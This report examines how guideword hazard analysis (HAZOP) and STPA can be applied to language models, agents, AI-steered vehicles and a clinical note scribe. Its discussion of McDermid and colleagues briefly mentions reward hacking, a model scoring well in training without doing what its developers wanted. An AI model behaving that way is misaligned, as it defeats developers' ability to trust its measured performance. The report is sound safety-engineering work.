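# Applying guideword deviation analysis (HAZOP) to general-purpose language models and agents

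## How guideword analysis works and what it needs

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design one section at a time, asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended, and works out what harm or disruption would follow. The team keeps its questions systematic by using guidewords, which are short prompts such as "no", "more" and "reverse". The method comes from the British chemical company ICI, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a phenol plant. It is now routine in the process industries, and engineers have also applied it to software, railways and robots.

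A general-purpose language model is difficult to examine in a HAZOP meeting because its developer offers it for many tasks without listing them in advance. The same request can also produce different answers, and a model with access to email or a web browser can take sequences of actions that nobody specified. One response is that HAZOP makes sense only for a bounded deployment, in which the model's tasks, users, data, tools and permissions are stated. Whether that is right depends on what the method requires of the system under study.

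Most recent papers that combine HAZOP with language models use the model to analyse a chemical plant, rather than analysing the model itself. For example, in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write worksheets from a plant diagram and found that only 19 to 37% of the resulting scenarios were semantically valid.

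### From node to worksheet

The standard for the method is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC's) *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC 61882, 2016). Under it, the team first divides the system into parts, which most practitioners call nodes. In a plant, a node is usually a length of pipe or a vessel, but a node can also be a step in a procedure, a clause in a contract or a signal in a control system. Each node must be sized so that someone can state its design intent, which IEC defines as the range of behaviour the designer wants or specifies. The team then breaks the intent into parameters (IEC calls them "properties") such as flow, temperature or composition. For nodes that handle data, it can help to describe the intent as an input from a source, an activity performed on it, and an output to a destination.

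The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a meeting in which a team examines one pipe at a time. The process designer explains the pipe's purpose and operating conditions, and the discussion leader then takes the team through the guidewords. A guideword joined to a parameter names a deviation, so "no" and "flow" give "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist. If the consequence and its likelihood together warrant action, the secretary records the problem and the name of the person who must deal with it. The team does not stop to solve it, since the meeting's main aim is to find problems. After the last guideword, someone highlights the pipe on the drawing and the team moves to the next one.

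IEC gives seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. The meanings in the table follow the standard. The right-hand column illustrates each word by applying it to a line that carries cooling water to a condenser, the vessel in which hot vapour turns back into liquid.

| Guideword | Meaning in IEC 61882 | On a cooling-water line |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the design intent | No water flows |
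| More | Quantitative increase | Too much water flows |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Too little water flows |
| As well as | Qualitative increase: the intent plus something extra | Sludge travels with the water |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease: only some of the intent | Water arrives without its corrosion inhibitor |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Water runs back from the condenser |
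| Other than | Complete substitution | Air fills the line |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Water starts an hour ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Water starts an hour behind schedule |
| Before | Too soon in the order of events | Water stops before the burner does |
| After | Too late in the order of events | Water starts after the vapour arrives |

Some combinations of guideword and parameter make no sense, such as "no temperature", an example from the process-safety consultancy Primatech. Others need interpretation. For example, "as well as flow" can mean something else that happens while the liquid flows, such as foaming or a chemical reaction. IEC puts guidewords and parameters in a matrix in which several cells may stay empty, and the study leader usually picks the usable cells beforehand.

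Suppose the intent of the cooling-water line is to deliver 20 cubic metres of water an hour, at no more than 25 °C, while the distillation column upstream is hot. The worksheet might then include the following three rows, which are invented for illustration.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops; a fitter leaves a valve shut | Vapour stops condensing; pressure rises in condenser and column | Vent on the condenser, which lets flammable vapour out | Temperature alarm on the vent; automatic cut-off of gas to the burner |
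| Sludge as well as water | Strainer tears | Deposits slow the cooling over several weeks | Yearly cleaning | Log the outlet temperature and watch the trend |
| Water starts after the vapour arrives | Operator takes the start-up steps in the wrong order | Pressure rises during start-up | Written procedure | Interlock that keeps the burner off until water flows |

The New South Wales Department of Planning's sample study of a fictitious kerosene recovery refinery treats the same event differently. The node is the condenser, the deviation is "high pressure", and the loss of cooling water is the cause. The team asked for an investigation of a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and a new orientation for the water lines. Later analysis found that the sensor and the new orientation were sufficient and that the backup supply was not justified.

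So a single event can be a deviation on one node and a cause on the next. Primatech reports that practitioners often confuse the two, or record a consequence as the deviation. For example, when the wrong gasket is fitted and leaks, the deviation is the wrong specification and the leak is a consequence. To separate causes, deviations and consequences, analysts need nodes small enough that causes come in at one end and consequences leave at the other. If the node is an entire language model, most of the chain from cause to consequence occurs inside it.

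### What the method assumes

According to IEC, the examination requires an accurate and complete representation of the design. In a plant this is normally the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. The design also has to stay fixed. The finished study must correspond to the final design intent, and IEC recommends reviewing old studies at regular intervals in case the intent or the hazards have changed. This condition is harder to meet than it looks for a model that a supplier hosts and updates, because the model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

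The stated intent is the baseline for every row, and it is a weak point even in analyses of piping. IEC notes that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, though it also wants designers to identify every reasonably foreseen use and misuse. Primatech finds that defining the intent is hard in practice, though the concept is simple, and that many teams skip this step and pick parameters from a checklist, which probably makes them miss scenarios. It advises writing the intent of each node first and extracting the parameters from that.

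The parameters also have to be listable. According to IEC, the result is comprehensive only if the parameters cover all aspects of the intent and the guidewords cover all possible deviations. Primatech goes further and holds that applying a standard guideword to some parameter can generate any conceivable deviation. That may well be true, but someone still has to name the parameter. Even "other than", which catches any deviation in a named parameter, can't be applied to one that nobody has named.

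Finally, people have to be able to judge the rows. The New South Wales Department of Planning suggests a team of about five to eight. For a new chemical plant, the team could include the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers and the future operations manager, with a chairperson independent of the plant. They estimate most risks from experience and use calculations for the major ones. Someone on the team has probably seen a pump stop and knows how the pressure changed. The judgement is also slow, and Primatech's rule of thumb is two hours for a simple node and four to six hours or more for a complex one.

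The engineering work closest to the language-model problem concerns robots that touch people. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, adapted the method to machines with non-deterministic software in unstructured surroundings. It takes the nodes and parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software. One of the robots was a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient", and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 possible deviations. Applying "no" to the condition that the battery holds enough charge gives a scenario in which the robot starts to lift a patient and stops halfway. The hazard is a fall, and the recommendation was to work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand.

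Guiochet also applied guidewords to the messages that pass between robot and user. "Other than" applied to the recipient means the message goes to the wrong object, "more than" applied to the message means it is sent more often than intended, and "part of" applied to its contents means values are missing. These interpretations need little change to fit a program that sends emails.

In each of three robot projects, analysts considered between about 1,000 and 2,500 deviations drawn from use cases and message diagrams, and the study took less than half a person-month. Many deviations yielded nothing useful. For one factory robot, the analyst examined 2,196 message deviations, could give a meaning to 87, and made recommendations for 36.

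These figures suggest that the analysis takes a manageable amount of work, but only for systems of that kind. Each project began with 9 to 15 use cases that the analysts had modelled and then checked with robotics and domain experts. Guiochet warns that the results of a HAZOP may be questionable when its boundary is "too vast or not well defined", or when there are too many or too few guidewords. All three projects had a boundary, so they do not test that warning. Guiochet adds that there was no systematic procedure for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the adaptation depended on the skill of whoever made it. Engineers have since proposed some procedures for AI.

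### Sampling, the agent loop and three difficulties

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Other software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Suppose three tokens are possible at some point, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Two runs will draw the same token there with probability 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555. If a reply contains ten such points, two runs match throughout with probability 0.555¹⁰, or about three times in a thousand. An operator can have the software always take the most likely token, which removes most of this variation for identical requests, but rewording the request slightly can still change the answer.

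An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file reader, a mailbox or a browser. The model writes a call to one of them. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, so each result affects what the model does next. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

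This creates three difficulties for a HAZOP, which are tested in seven cases ranging from factory vehicles to an agent on the open web. The first is open-ended function. A pipe has an intent because somebody installed it for a purpose. The intent of a general-purpose model as a whole is something like "respond well to whatever the user asks". A team can apply guidewords such as "less" to that intent, but can't judge the resulting deviation without knowing the task, the user and the standard of comparison. Vehicle engineers narrow a similar question by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to behave properly.

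Another difficulty is that a model's outputs vary and have no single right answer. Variation alone isn't a problem for the method, since IEC's design intent is already a range and the flow in a real pipe also varies. But a designer can mark the acceptable range on a scale of flow rates, and most written answers have no such scale. Two good summaries of the same document can share almost no sentences, while a bad summary can match a good one except for a single wrong number. Sampling also weakens a filter that plant teams rely on. Teams following the New South Wales procedure ask early on whether a deviation is possible, and move on if it isn't. With a sampled model, almost any deviation is possible, so the team has to rely on likelihood and consequence, which it knows less about.

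The remaining difficulty is that an agent's action sequences have no fixed limit. With ten tools and six steps, there are a million possible sequences of tool use, even ignoring what the agent could write into each call. A chemical plant also has endless possible chains of events, but HAZOP analysts handle these by taking one deviation at a time and using the plant drawing to see what connects to what. Guiochet's message tables similarly rely on diagrams of the intended order of messages, without which "before" and "after" have no meaning. An agent chooses the order of its actions as it runs, so no such order is fixed in advance.

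### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) may look like a better starting point than HAZOP for a system that acts. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) presents STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2019) describes four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, models who or what controls what, identifies unsafe control actions, and then looks for scenarios that would cause them. A control action is a command from a controller to the process it controls, and feedback goes from the process back to the controller.

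Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe, using an aircraft's automatic brakes as the example. The types and brake examples in the table come from the handbook, but the pairing with guidewords is this report's illustration.

| Type of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes | Nearest guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action leads to a hazard | No braking during the landing roll | No |
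| Providing the action leads to a hazard | Braking during a normal take-off; weak or lopsided braking on landing | As well as, other than; more, less or reverse for its strength and direction |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Early, late, before, after |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed | Less or more, applied to duration |

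The match is close, though "part of" has no obvious counterpart. Leveson also compares the two methods more generally, writing that STPA has its own "guidewords", which are based on lack of control, whereas HAZOP's are based on deviations of physical parameters.

A HAZOP row records a departure from intent, which may lead to nothing worse than lost production. An unsafe control action in STPA must lead to one of the hazards on the analyst's list, and it can be unsafe even when every component does what its designers specified. STPA can also start from a less detailed design description. According to the *STPA Handbook*, an analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and fill in the rest as the design develops. An agent fits this structure fairly easily, with the model as the controller, a tool call as the control action, the mailbox or website as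 the controlled process, and the tool's result as the feedback.

The handbook describes the four types as provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts that make an action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist that an analyst must name the context when calling an action unsafe, since engineers would never build in a command that was unsafe everywhere. Braking, for example, is dangerous during take-off and necessary after landing. An aircraft has a manageable number of such phases, but whether an agent's "send email" is harmless depends on the recipient, the content, what the user asked for and what the agent had just read.

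## Vehicles steered by AI

Several research groups have applied guideword analysis to vehicles steered by machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Like a language model, this software has no document that sets out how it should respond to every input, and it can always encounter something its examples lacked. But a vehicle's owner can state its job in a sentence or two, so these studies help to separate the problems of learned software from the problems of having no fixed task.

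### A worksheet for a factory vehicle

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts HAZOP to a small self-driving flatbed in a factory. Colin Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The vehicle carries raw materials to the machines that process them and finished parts to the next station. It has cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and doesn't follow wires or tracks in the floor. An AI "black box" makes every steering and speed decision and has to avoid people, pallets, moving equipment and other vehicles.

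Chambers argues that HAZOP was designed for deterministic systems and misses risks from training data and uncertain algorithms. The modified version therefore adds new guidewords. The table condenses the five rows Chambers presented.

| Node and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation system: sensor input | Misinterpretation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensor calibration drift | Collision with structures or people; production line stops | Validate sensor data in real time; test in all likely environments |
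| Object detection: training data quality | Bias amplification | Biased detection of some objects, such as dark ones | Unbalanced training data with too little variety | Vehicle misses obstacles or people | Add unusual cases to the training data; track detection |
| Path planning: model confidence | Overconfidence | Vehicle attempts risky manoeuvres around obstacles | Poor validation of confidence scores; no measure of uncertainty | Collision; damaged goods; system lockout | Include uncertainty in path planning; make confidence scores explainable |
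| Control system: algorithm state | Drift | Performance degrades over time and movements become erratic | Changed surroundings; concept drift; ageing equipment | Unpredictable behaviour; lower throughput; possible minor collisions | Detect drift in real time; adapt the control strategy |
| Decision-making unit: feature importance | Generalisation failure | Vehicle responds badly to a new arrangement of obstacles | Too few novel scenarios in training; overfitting | Vehicle gets stuck and needs manual help | Simulate more situations; use transfer learning |

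Concept drift means the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes after training, for example when a factory switches to a different kind of pallet. Overfitting means a model matches its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones. The existing safeguards are remote override, emergency stop buttons, reduced-speed zones and limits on where the vehicle may go. Most of them work regardless of what went wrong inside the software, because stopping a slow factory vehicle is usually safe.

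Chambers calls the worksheet "conceptual", and the work carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect HSE policy. HSE requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work, but the law it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so a factory could use the worksheet but doesn't have to. Chambers says only that the approach is an initial step that could help to meet regulatory expectations for "simple AI based systems".

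The case study shows that an analyst can fill in such a worksheet. Chambers does not compare the new guidewords with the standard ones, so it is unclear whether using them identifies more hazards. Chambers reports that most of the AI-related hazards originated in the data pipeline and the algorithms. This result was likely from the start, because the assessment left out hardware faults and several guidewords refer to data or algorithms.

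A companion calculation is more informative about AI safeguards. Chambers assumes that drift causes a serious navigation error once in ten years. Four safeguards could then prevent a collision, each with an assumed probability of failing when needed: software that detects anomalies (0.1), a remote operator (0.1), a separate lidar system (0.01) and an emergency stop button (0.1). Multiplying the error rate by these probabilities gives one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000 years.

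The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector could fail together with the main model if both learned from similar data. Without the detector, the estimate becomes one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button both need an operator to react. If those two also fail together, the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years and misses the target by a factor of ten.

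### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

An earlier paper by Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, examined the learned software in more depth. It proposed a method called HILLS and tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks itself there. YOLO, a neural network, detects and locates objects in the vehicle's camera images and passes the results to the software that plans the vehicle's path.

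The intent for the vehicle was fairly specific. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), a related study, lists mission properties that include recognising every asset due for inspection, avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum distance from assets and docking safely. The tests took place in a simulated wave tank containing six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

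HILLS divides the system into three levels and runs a separate HAZOP on each. The underwater study has eleven nodes, and the examples in the table come from its worksheets.

| Level | Nodes | Example deviation | Possible cause | Result | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | User; hardware; data transmission | No action | Camera sends no data | Erratic trajectory | Acoustic guidance as a second sense |
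| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; deployment; localisation | Wrong label | People make mistakes when labelling images | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection | Wrong extraction | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image data | Loss of image information | Choose a suitable type of pooling |

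Qi and colleagues call parameters "attributes"; in "no action", the attribute is "action". Deviations at the lower two levels are only "latent hazards", because they can't injure anyone until they affect the hardware. The lower levels are useful because they explain causes. The team can record at the system level that the model misclassified an object, but it has to look at the labels or the training to find out why.

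Qi and colleagues kept "no" and gave "part of", "less" and "more" new meanings for data and settings. They added five guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Wrong" is close to the standard "other than", and "incomplete" is close to "part of". The last two are narrower. "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means that some of the data can't be labelled.

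Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guidewords is quite subjective. This matters more than usual in HILLS because the method uses shared guidewords to link the levels. If "no" appears in "no localisation" at one level and "no action" at another, the team should consider whether one causes the other. The link is lost if two experts use different guidewords for the same problem, and a shared guideword doesn't establish that one deviation causes the other.

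The level inside the model has a more basic problem. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that developers do not explicitly specify what a learned function does. For example, nobody wrote down what a given layer of the network should extract from an image of a pipe. An analyst can judge the extraction wrong only by seeing that the final output is wrong, so the intent at this level comes from the vehicle's task.

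Some of the people behind HILLS later turned to STPA. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 studies and found that nearly all modelled only the system's operation, not how developers had built and trained it. Their version, DeepSTPA, keeps the lifecycle and the model's layers from HILLS. They applied it to object detection on underwater vehicles and to automatic emergency braking in a car. The HILLS paper had already named STPA as planned future work, so the move doesn't mean that HAZOP had failed.

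### Neutral guidewords and named failures

The standard guidewords are neutral. "More" can apply to flow, speed or brightness, and it doesn't indicate what went wrong. But "drift" and "bias amplification" already name a failure or its cause. Chambers's worksheet lists "concept drift" as one of the causes in the "drift" row, and the collision calculation treats it as the event that starts the sequence. Chambers also lists "contextual misinterpretation" as a failure mode in a separate analysis that starts from known ways components fail.

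Learned software doesn't necessarily need special guidewords. Molloy and McDermid kept most of the standard ones for the cameras and radar of a self-driving car. "No" means the system misses an object, "other than" means it misclassifies the object, and "reverse" means a value has the wrong sign, so a pedestrian walking away seems to be approaching. They added one guideword, "intermittent", for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again.

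The guidewords "late" and "intermittent" both describe failures in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software was late to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, doing so only 1.2 seconds before impact. Its earlier classifications were intermittent, and each time they changed, the software discarded its record of her movement.

Neutral guidewords can also produce useful rows from combinations that look pointless. "Reverse" applied to the distance to the car ahead gives a physically impossible negative distance. Molloy and McDermid still derive a requirement from it, that the system must detect and reject impossible values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to such values. A team working from a list of typical AI failures would probably not have thought of this requirement.

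The drawback is the time it takes. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied 17 guidewords to 52 parameters of a general computer-vision system, from the light source to the algorithm. The 884 combinations led to 947 meaningful entries, because some combinations had several meanings and others had none. The work took a year and produced a checklist of situations that are difficult for computer vision, which developers can compare with their test images. Zendel and colleagues used neutral guidewords to produce a list of failures, whereas Chambers starts from a list, which is much quicker but mainly finds failures that someone already knew about.

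Engineers still use neutral guidewords for new AI systems. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. They used five guidewords from a software version of HAZOP: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Value" covers misread sensor data and excessive force. Combining this analysis with STPA, they found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misinterpretation of the system's state. Chambers's worksheet starts from misinterpretation instead of arriving at it through the analysis.

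Combining Chambers's guidewords with other parameters shows how neutral each guideword is. The combinations below are worked examples for the same factory vehicle and do not come from Chambers.

| Guideword | New parameter | Deviation | What the team gains | What the team may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Stopping distance | The vehicle needs slightly more room every week as its tyres wear | A change too slow for a daily check to reveal | A sudden change, such as oil on the floor |
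| Overconfidence | Estimate of battery charge | The vehicle starts a trip that it can't finish | An estimate with no safety margin | An estimate that is too low, late or absent |
| Bias amplification | Choice of route | The vehicle overuses aisles that were common in training | A cause in the training data | A poor route with any other cause |
| Bias amplification | Weight of the load | No clear meaning | Nothing | An overloaded vehicle |

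"Drift" is the best candidate. None of the standard guidewords refers to gradual change, so "drift" could be a useful addition, like "intermittent". The team would still need "more" and "less" to specify the direction in which a value drifts.

"Overconfidence" is the guideword "more" applied to the parameter "model confidence", so the parameter is the useful new element in Chambers's row. The team can apply the other guidewords to it too. With "less", the vehicle stops for shadows and blocks an aisle. With "late", the confidence score falls only after the vehicle has entered a narrow gap. With "other than", the score belongs to a different obstacle.

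"Bias amplification" is the least flexible of the three, but without it a team of mechanical and electrical engineers might never ask about training data. The neutral alternative is to apply "part of" to the objects that the vehicle detects, and then ask which ones it misses. These could include dark objects, a glass panel, a kneeling worker or a forklift's raised forks. Unbalanced training data might explain why it misses dark objects and the kneeling worker, while the forks may be above the camera's view.

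These examples suggest using neutral guidewords to find deviations and named failures as prompts for their causes. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They treat distributional shift and reward hacking as general causes of failure, from which analysts must work out the specific failures for each application. Distributional shift means that a system's inputs differ from those it learned from, and reward hacking means that a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, analysts would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are large enough to detect at the same distance.

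### From the shop floor to a language model

All five of Chambers's rows depend on the vehicle's job. Mistaking a shiny floor for open space is dangerous because the vehicle drives into open space; a fixed camera that counts stock could make the same mistake and only produce a wrong total. Poor detection of dark objects matters because people on a shop floor may wear dark overalls. To identify "overconfidence", an analyst needs a required clearance, and to identify "drift", a measure of performance such as completed deliveries or near misses. To identify "generalisation failure", the analyst needs to know the correct response to an obstacle, which here is to stop or go around it.

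Judging how serious an error is may require knowing the details of the situation as well as the task. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud as a crossing truck, which was probably harmless because the image would disappear as the car moved on. Another Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light, which could make a car slow unexpectedly and cause a rear-end collision. Both are recognition errors, and only the traffic situation determines how serious they are. McDermid and colleagues note that the same humanoid robot would also need different controls in a care home and in a factory. In a care home the main concern is the force it uses on frail people, while in a factory it may be whether maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before they approach.

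Chambers's five guidewords would apply to a language model to different degrees. "Misinterpretation" applies easily, since a model can misread a request or a document. But it could describe almost any bad answer, so it helps only if the team knows what the right reading was. "Overconfidence" also applies, but it is harder to measure in a language model than in a vehicle. Engineers can compare the vehicle's estimated clearances with real ones over thousands of trips. A team can make a similar comparison for a language model on questions with known answers, but not for most advice or open-ended writing.

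"Drift" means something different for a language model, because its learned parameters normally stay fixed until the supplier replaces the model. Its behaviour is therefore more likely to change suddenly than gradually. The world does change gradually, so the facts in the training data go out of date. "Bias amplification" can occur in a language model too, but a company that rents one usually can't inspect its training data. The company can instead test for unequal results if it has a specific use in mind, such as ranking job applicants.

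"Generalisation failure" is the hardest to transfer. An engineer can compare a new arrangement of obstacles with those in the vehicle's training and tests, and tell whether the vehicle was supposed to handle it. A general-purpose model has no list of intended tasks, so an unfamiliar request isn't outside its intended use. McDermid and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the term "deviation". They suggest that the term works up to a point for conventional systems, because a tight scope lets engineers specify what the system is deviating from. They think research is still needed on how to apply it to general-purpose AI.

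## A clinical note summariser

Some doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. Its language model may be general-purpose, but here it has a single task, and the doctor checks the draft before saving it. A HAZOP team could treat the prompt (the text the model receives) as one node and the note as another. Two good doctors would write up the same consultation in different words, so the team needs a way to tell whether a note is wrong or just different.

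### Errors in 450 notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors count the errors in notes of this kind. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each, mostly from a public set of mock GP appointments, and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes, so the error rates may not hold for current products.

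Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's totals.

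| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A larger share of hallucinations than omissions were major, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but the doctors found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An omission is probably also harder to catch on review, since nothing in the draft looks wrong.

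The totals combine results from good and bad prompts, and apparently from 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so they don't give the error rate of any one product. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues say their best prompts beat doctors, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their best experiment had 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. Both figures are lower, but different people counted the errors in the two studies.

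For the major errors, they used a risk grid from medical-device practice. It has five levels of harm, from "minor" (such as inconvenience to one patient) to "catastrophic" (such as several deaths), and five levels of likelihood, from under 1% to over 90%. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section with the next steps for colleagues and the patient.

### Guidewords for a sentence in a note

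Asgari and colleagues sorted the errors into types without using guidewords. The pairing in the table is worked here.

| Type of error in the study | Number | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a relevant fact is missing | 1,712 | No, if the whole topic is missing; part of, if a detail is |
| Fabrication: the note contains something nobody said | 82 | As well as |
| Causality: the note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 | As well as |
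| Negation: the note contradicts a relevant fact | 56 | Other than, or more exactly reverse |
| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | 33 | Other than |

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with raised blood pressure to stop taking ibuprofen and come back in two weeks for another reading. An acceptable sentence in the plan would be "Stop ibuprofen; recheck blood pressure in two weeks." The worksheet below is invented for illustration. The existing safeguard in every row is the doctor's review of the draft.

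| Guideword | What the note contains | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No plan at all | Nobody books the check | Reject any draft with an empty plan |
| Part of | "Recheck blood pressure in two weeks" | Another doctor prescribes ibuprofen again | List every drug named in the transcript beside the draft |
| As well as | The correct sentence and "start amlodipine 5 mg" | A colleague prescribes a drug that nobody chose | Highlight any drug or dose that isn't in the transcript |
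| Reverse | "Continue ibuprofen" | Blood pressure stays high | Show the matching passage of the transcript beside each item in the plan |
| Other than | "Stop aspirin" | The patient stops a drug that they may need | As for "reverse" |
| More | "Recheck in two months" | High blood pressure goes untreated for longer | Highlight numbers and intervals that differ from the transcript |
| Late | The correct sentence, three hours after the appointment | The doctor approves it without remembering the details | Set a time limit for drafts and warn when one is overdue |

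The study's error types would cover the first five rows. An annotator would presumably record the wrong interval as a kind of hallucination, without noting that it was too long. The late draft contains no error, so checking its text could never reveal the problem. Unlike the list of error types, the guidewords cover this kind of failure.

The team should examine both individual sentences and the sections that contain them as nodes. If the model invents a whole sentence, the team has no intended sentence to compare it with, and can spot the invention only when the node is the plan or the entire note.

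### How a note can deviate when many notes are correct

A note is acceptable if the transcript supports everything in it and it includes every clinically relevant fact from the transcript. Thousands of differently worded notes can meet both conditions. An "as well as" deviation breaks the first condition, while "no" and "part of" deviations break the second. "Other than" and "reverse" usually break both, because a wrong fact replaces the right one. To test both conditions, the doctors in the study checked the note for unsupported content and the transcript for facts the note had left out, which is why hallucinations and omissions have different denominators.

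The transcript therefore serves the same purpose as the marked range on a plant's flow meter. The team can use it to tell where the acceptable range ends without a reference answer.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from Britain's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, gives an example of a scribe with a very similar intent. The scribe summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and its maker does not intend it to provide suggestions or other information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". A summary that adds a drug nobody mentioned would deviate from the intent on that wording alone.

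Coverage is harder to judge than support, because someone has to decide what is relevant. A remark about a new dog is small talk in an appointment about a knee but may be important in one about asthma. Asgari and colleagues used two annotators per note because the judgement is subjective, and they say the right amount to leave out depends on the context and the reader. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects on related grounds to treating scribes as simple administrative tools, since scribes "identify, interpret and prioritise" what they hear. A team can therefore be more confident using "as well as" to find unsupported additions than using "part of" to find omissions.

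The transcript can also be wrong or incomplete. If the speech recognition transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", a note with the wrong dose is still faithful to the transcript. If the doctor examines a patient's chest in silence, the finding is missing from the transcript, and a note that omits it passes the check. The study started from finished transcripts, so it did not test these failures. A full HAZOP would need separate nodes for the recording and the transcription.

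A request for advice removes most of this structure. Suppose the doctor gives the same model the same transcript and asks what is wrong with the patient. A useful answer may well be something nobody said in the room, so the guideword "as well as" no longer identifies an error. The team would need another baseline, such as a clinical guideline or the opinions of several specialists, who might disagree. The MHRA makes the same distinction for legal purposes, classing a product that suggests diagnoses as a medical device but not one that only summarises the conversation. If someone asks whether to change jobs, the only baseline may be the facts they supplied.

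A request for a poem determines even less of the answer. If someone asks for a sonnet about autumn, a team can recognise thirteen lines as "less" and a poem about spring as "other than", because the request determines the length and the subject. But an image that nobody asked for isn't a deviation, and it may be the best thing in the poem. In general, guidewords can find errors only in the parts of an answer that the request or a source document determines.

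### The prompt as a node

The prompt is easier to specify than the note. The prompt's intent could be to give this scribe's model only the clinic's instructions and the complete transcript of this consultation, in order and with the speakers correctly labelled. The rows below were also worked out for this report.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation in the prompt | Likely effect on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
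| Instruction | Part of | The prompt doesn't ask for negative findings | "No chest pain" is missing |
| Instruction | As well as | The doctor adds a request for likely diagnoses | The note contains a diagnosis that nobody made |
| Context | Part of | The recording stops early | The plan is missing |
| Context | As well as | The previous patient's transcript is still in the prompt | The note mixes two patients |
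| Order | Before | The second half of the recording comes before the first | The note gives the old dose as the new one |
| Source | Other than | The software labels the patient's words as the doctor's | The patient's guess becomes a diagnosis |

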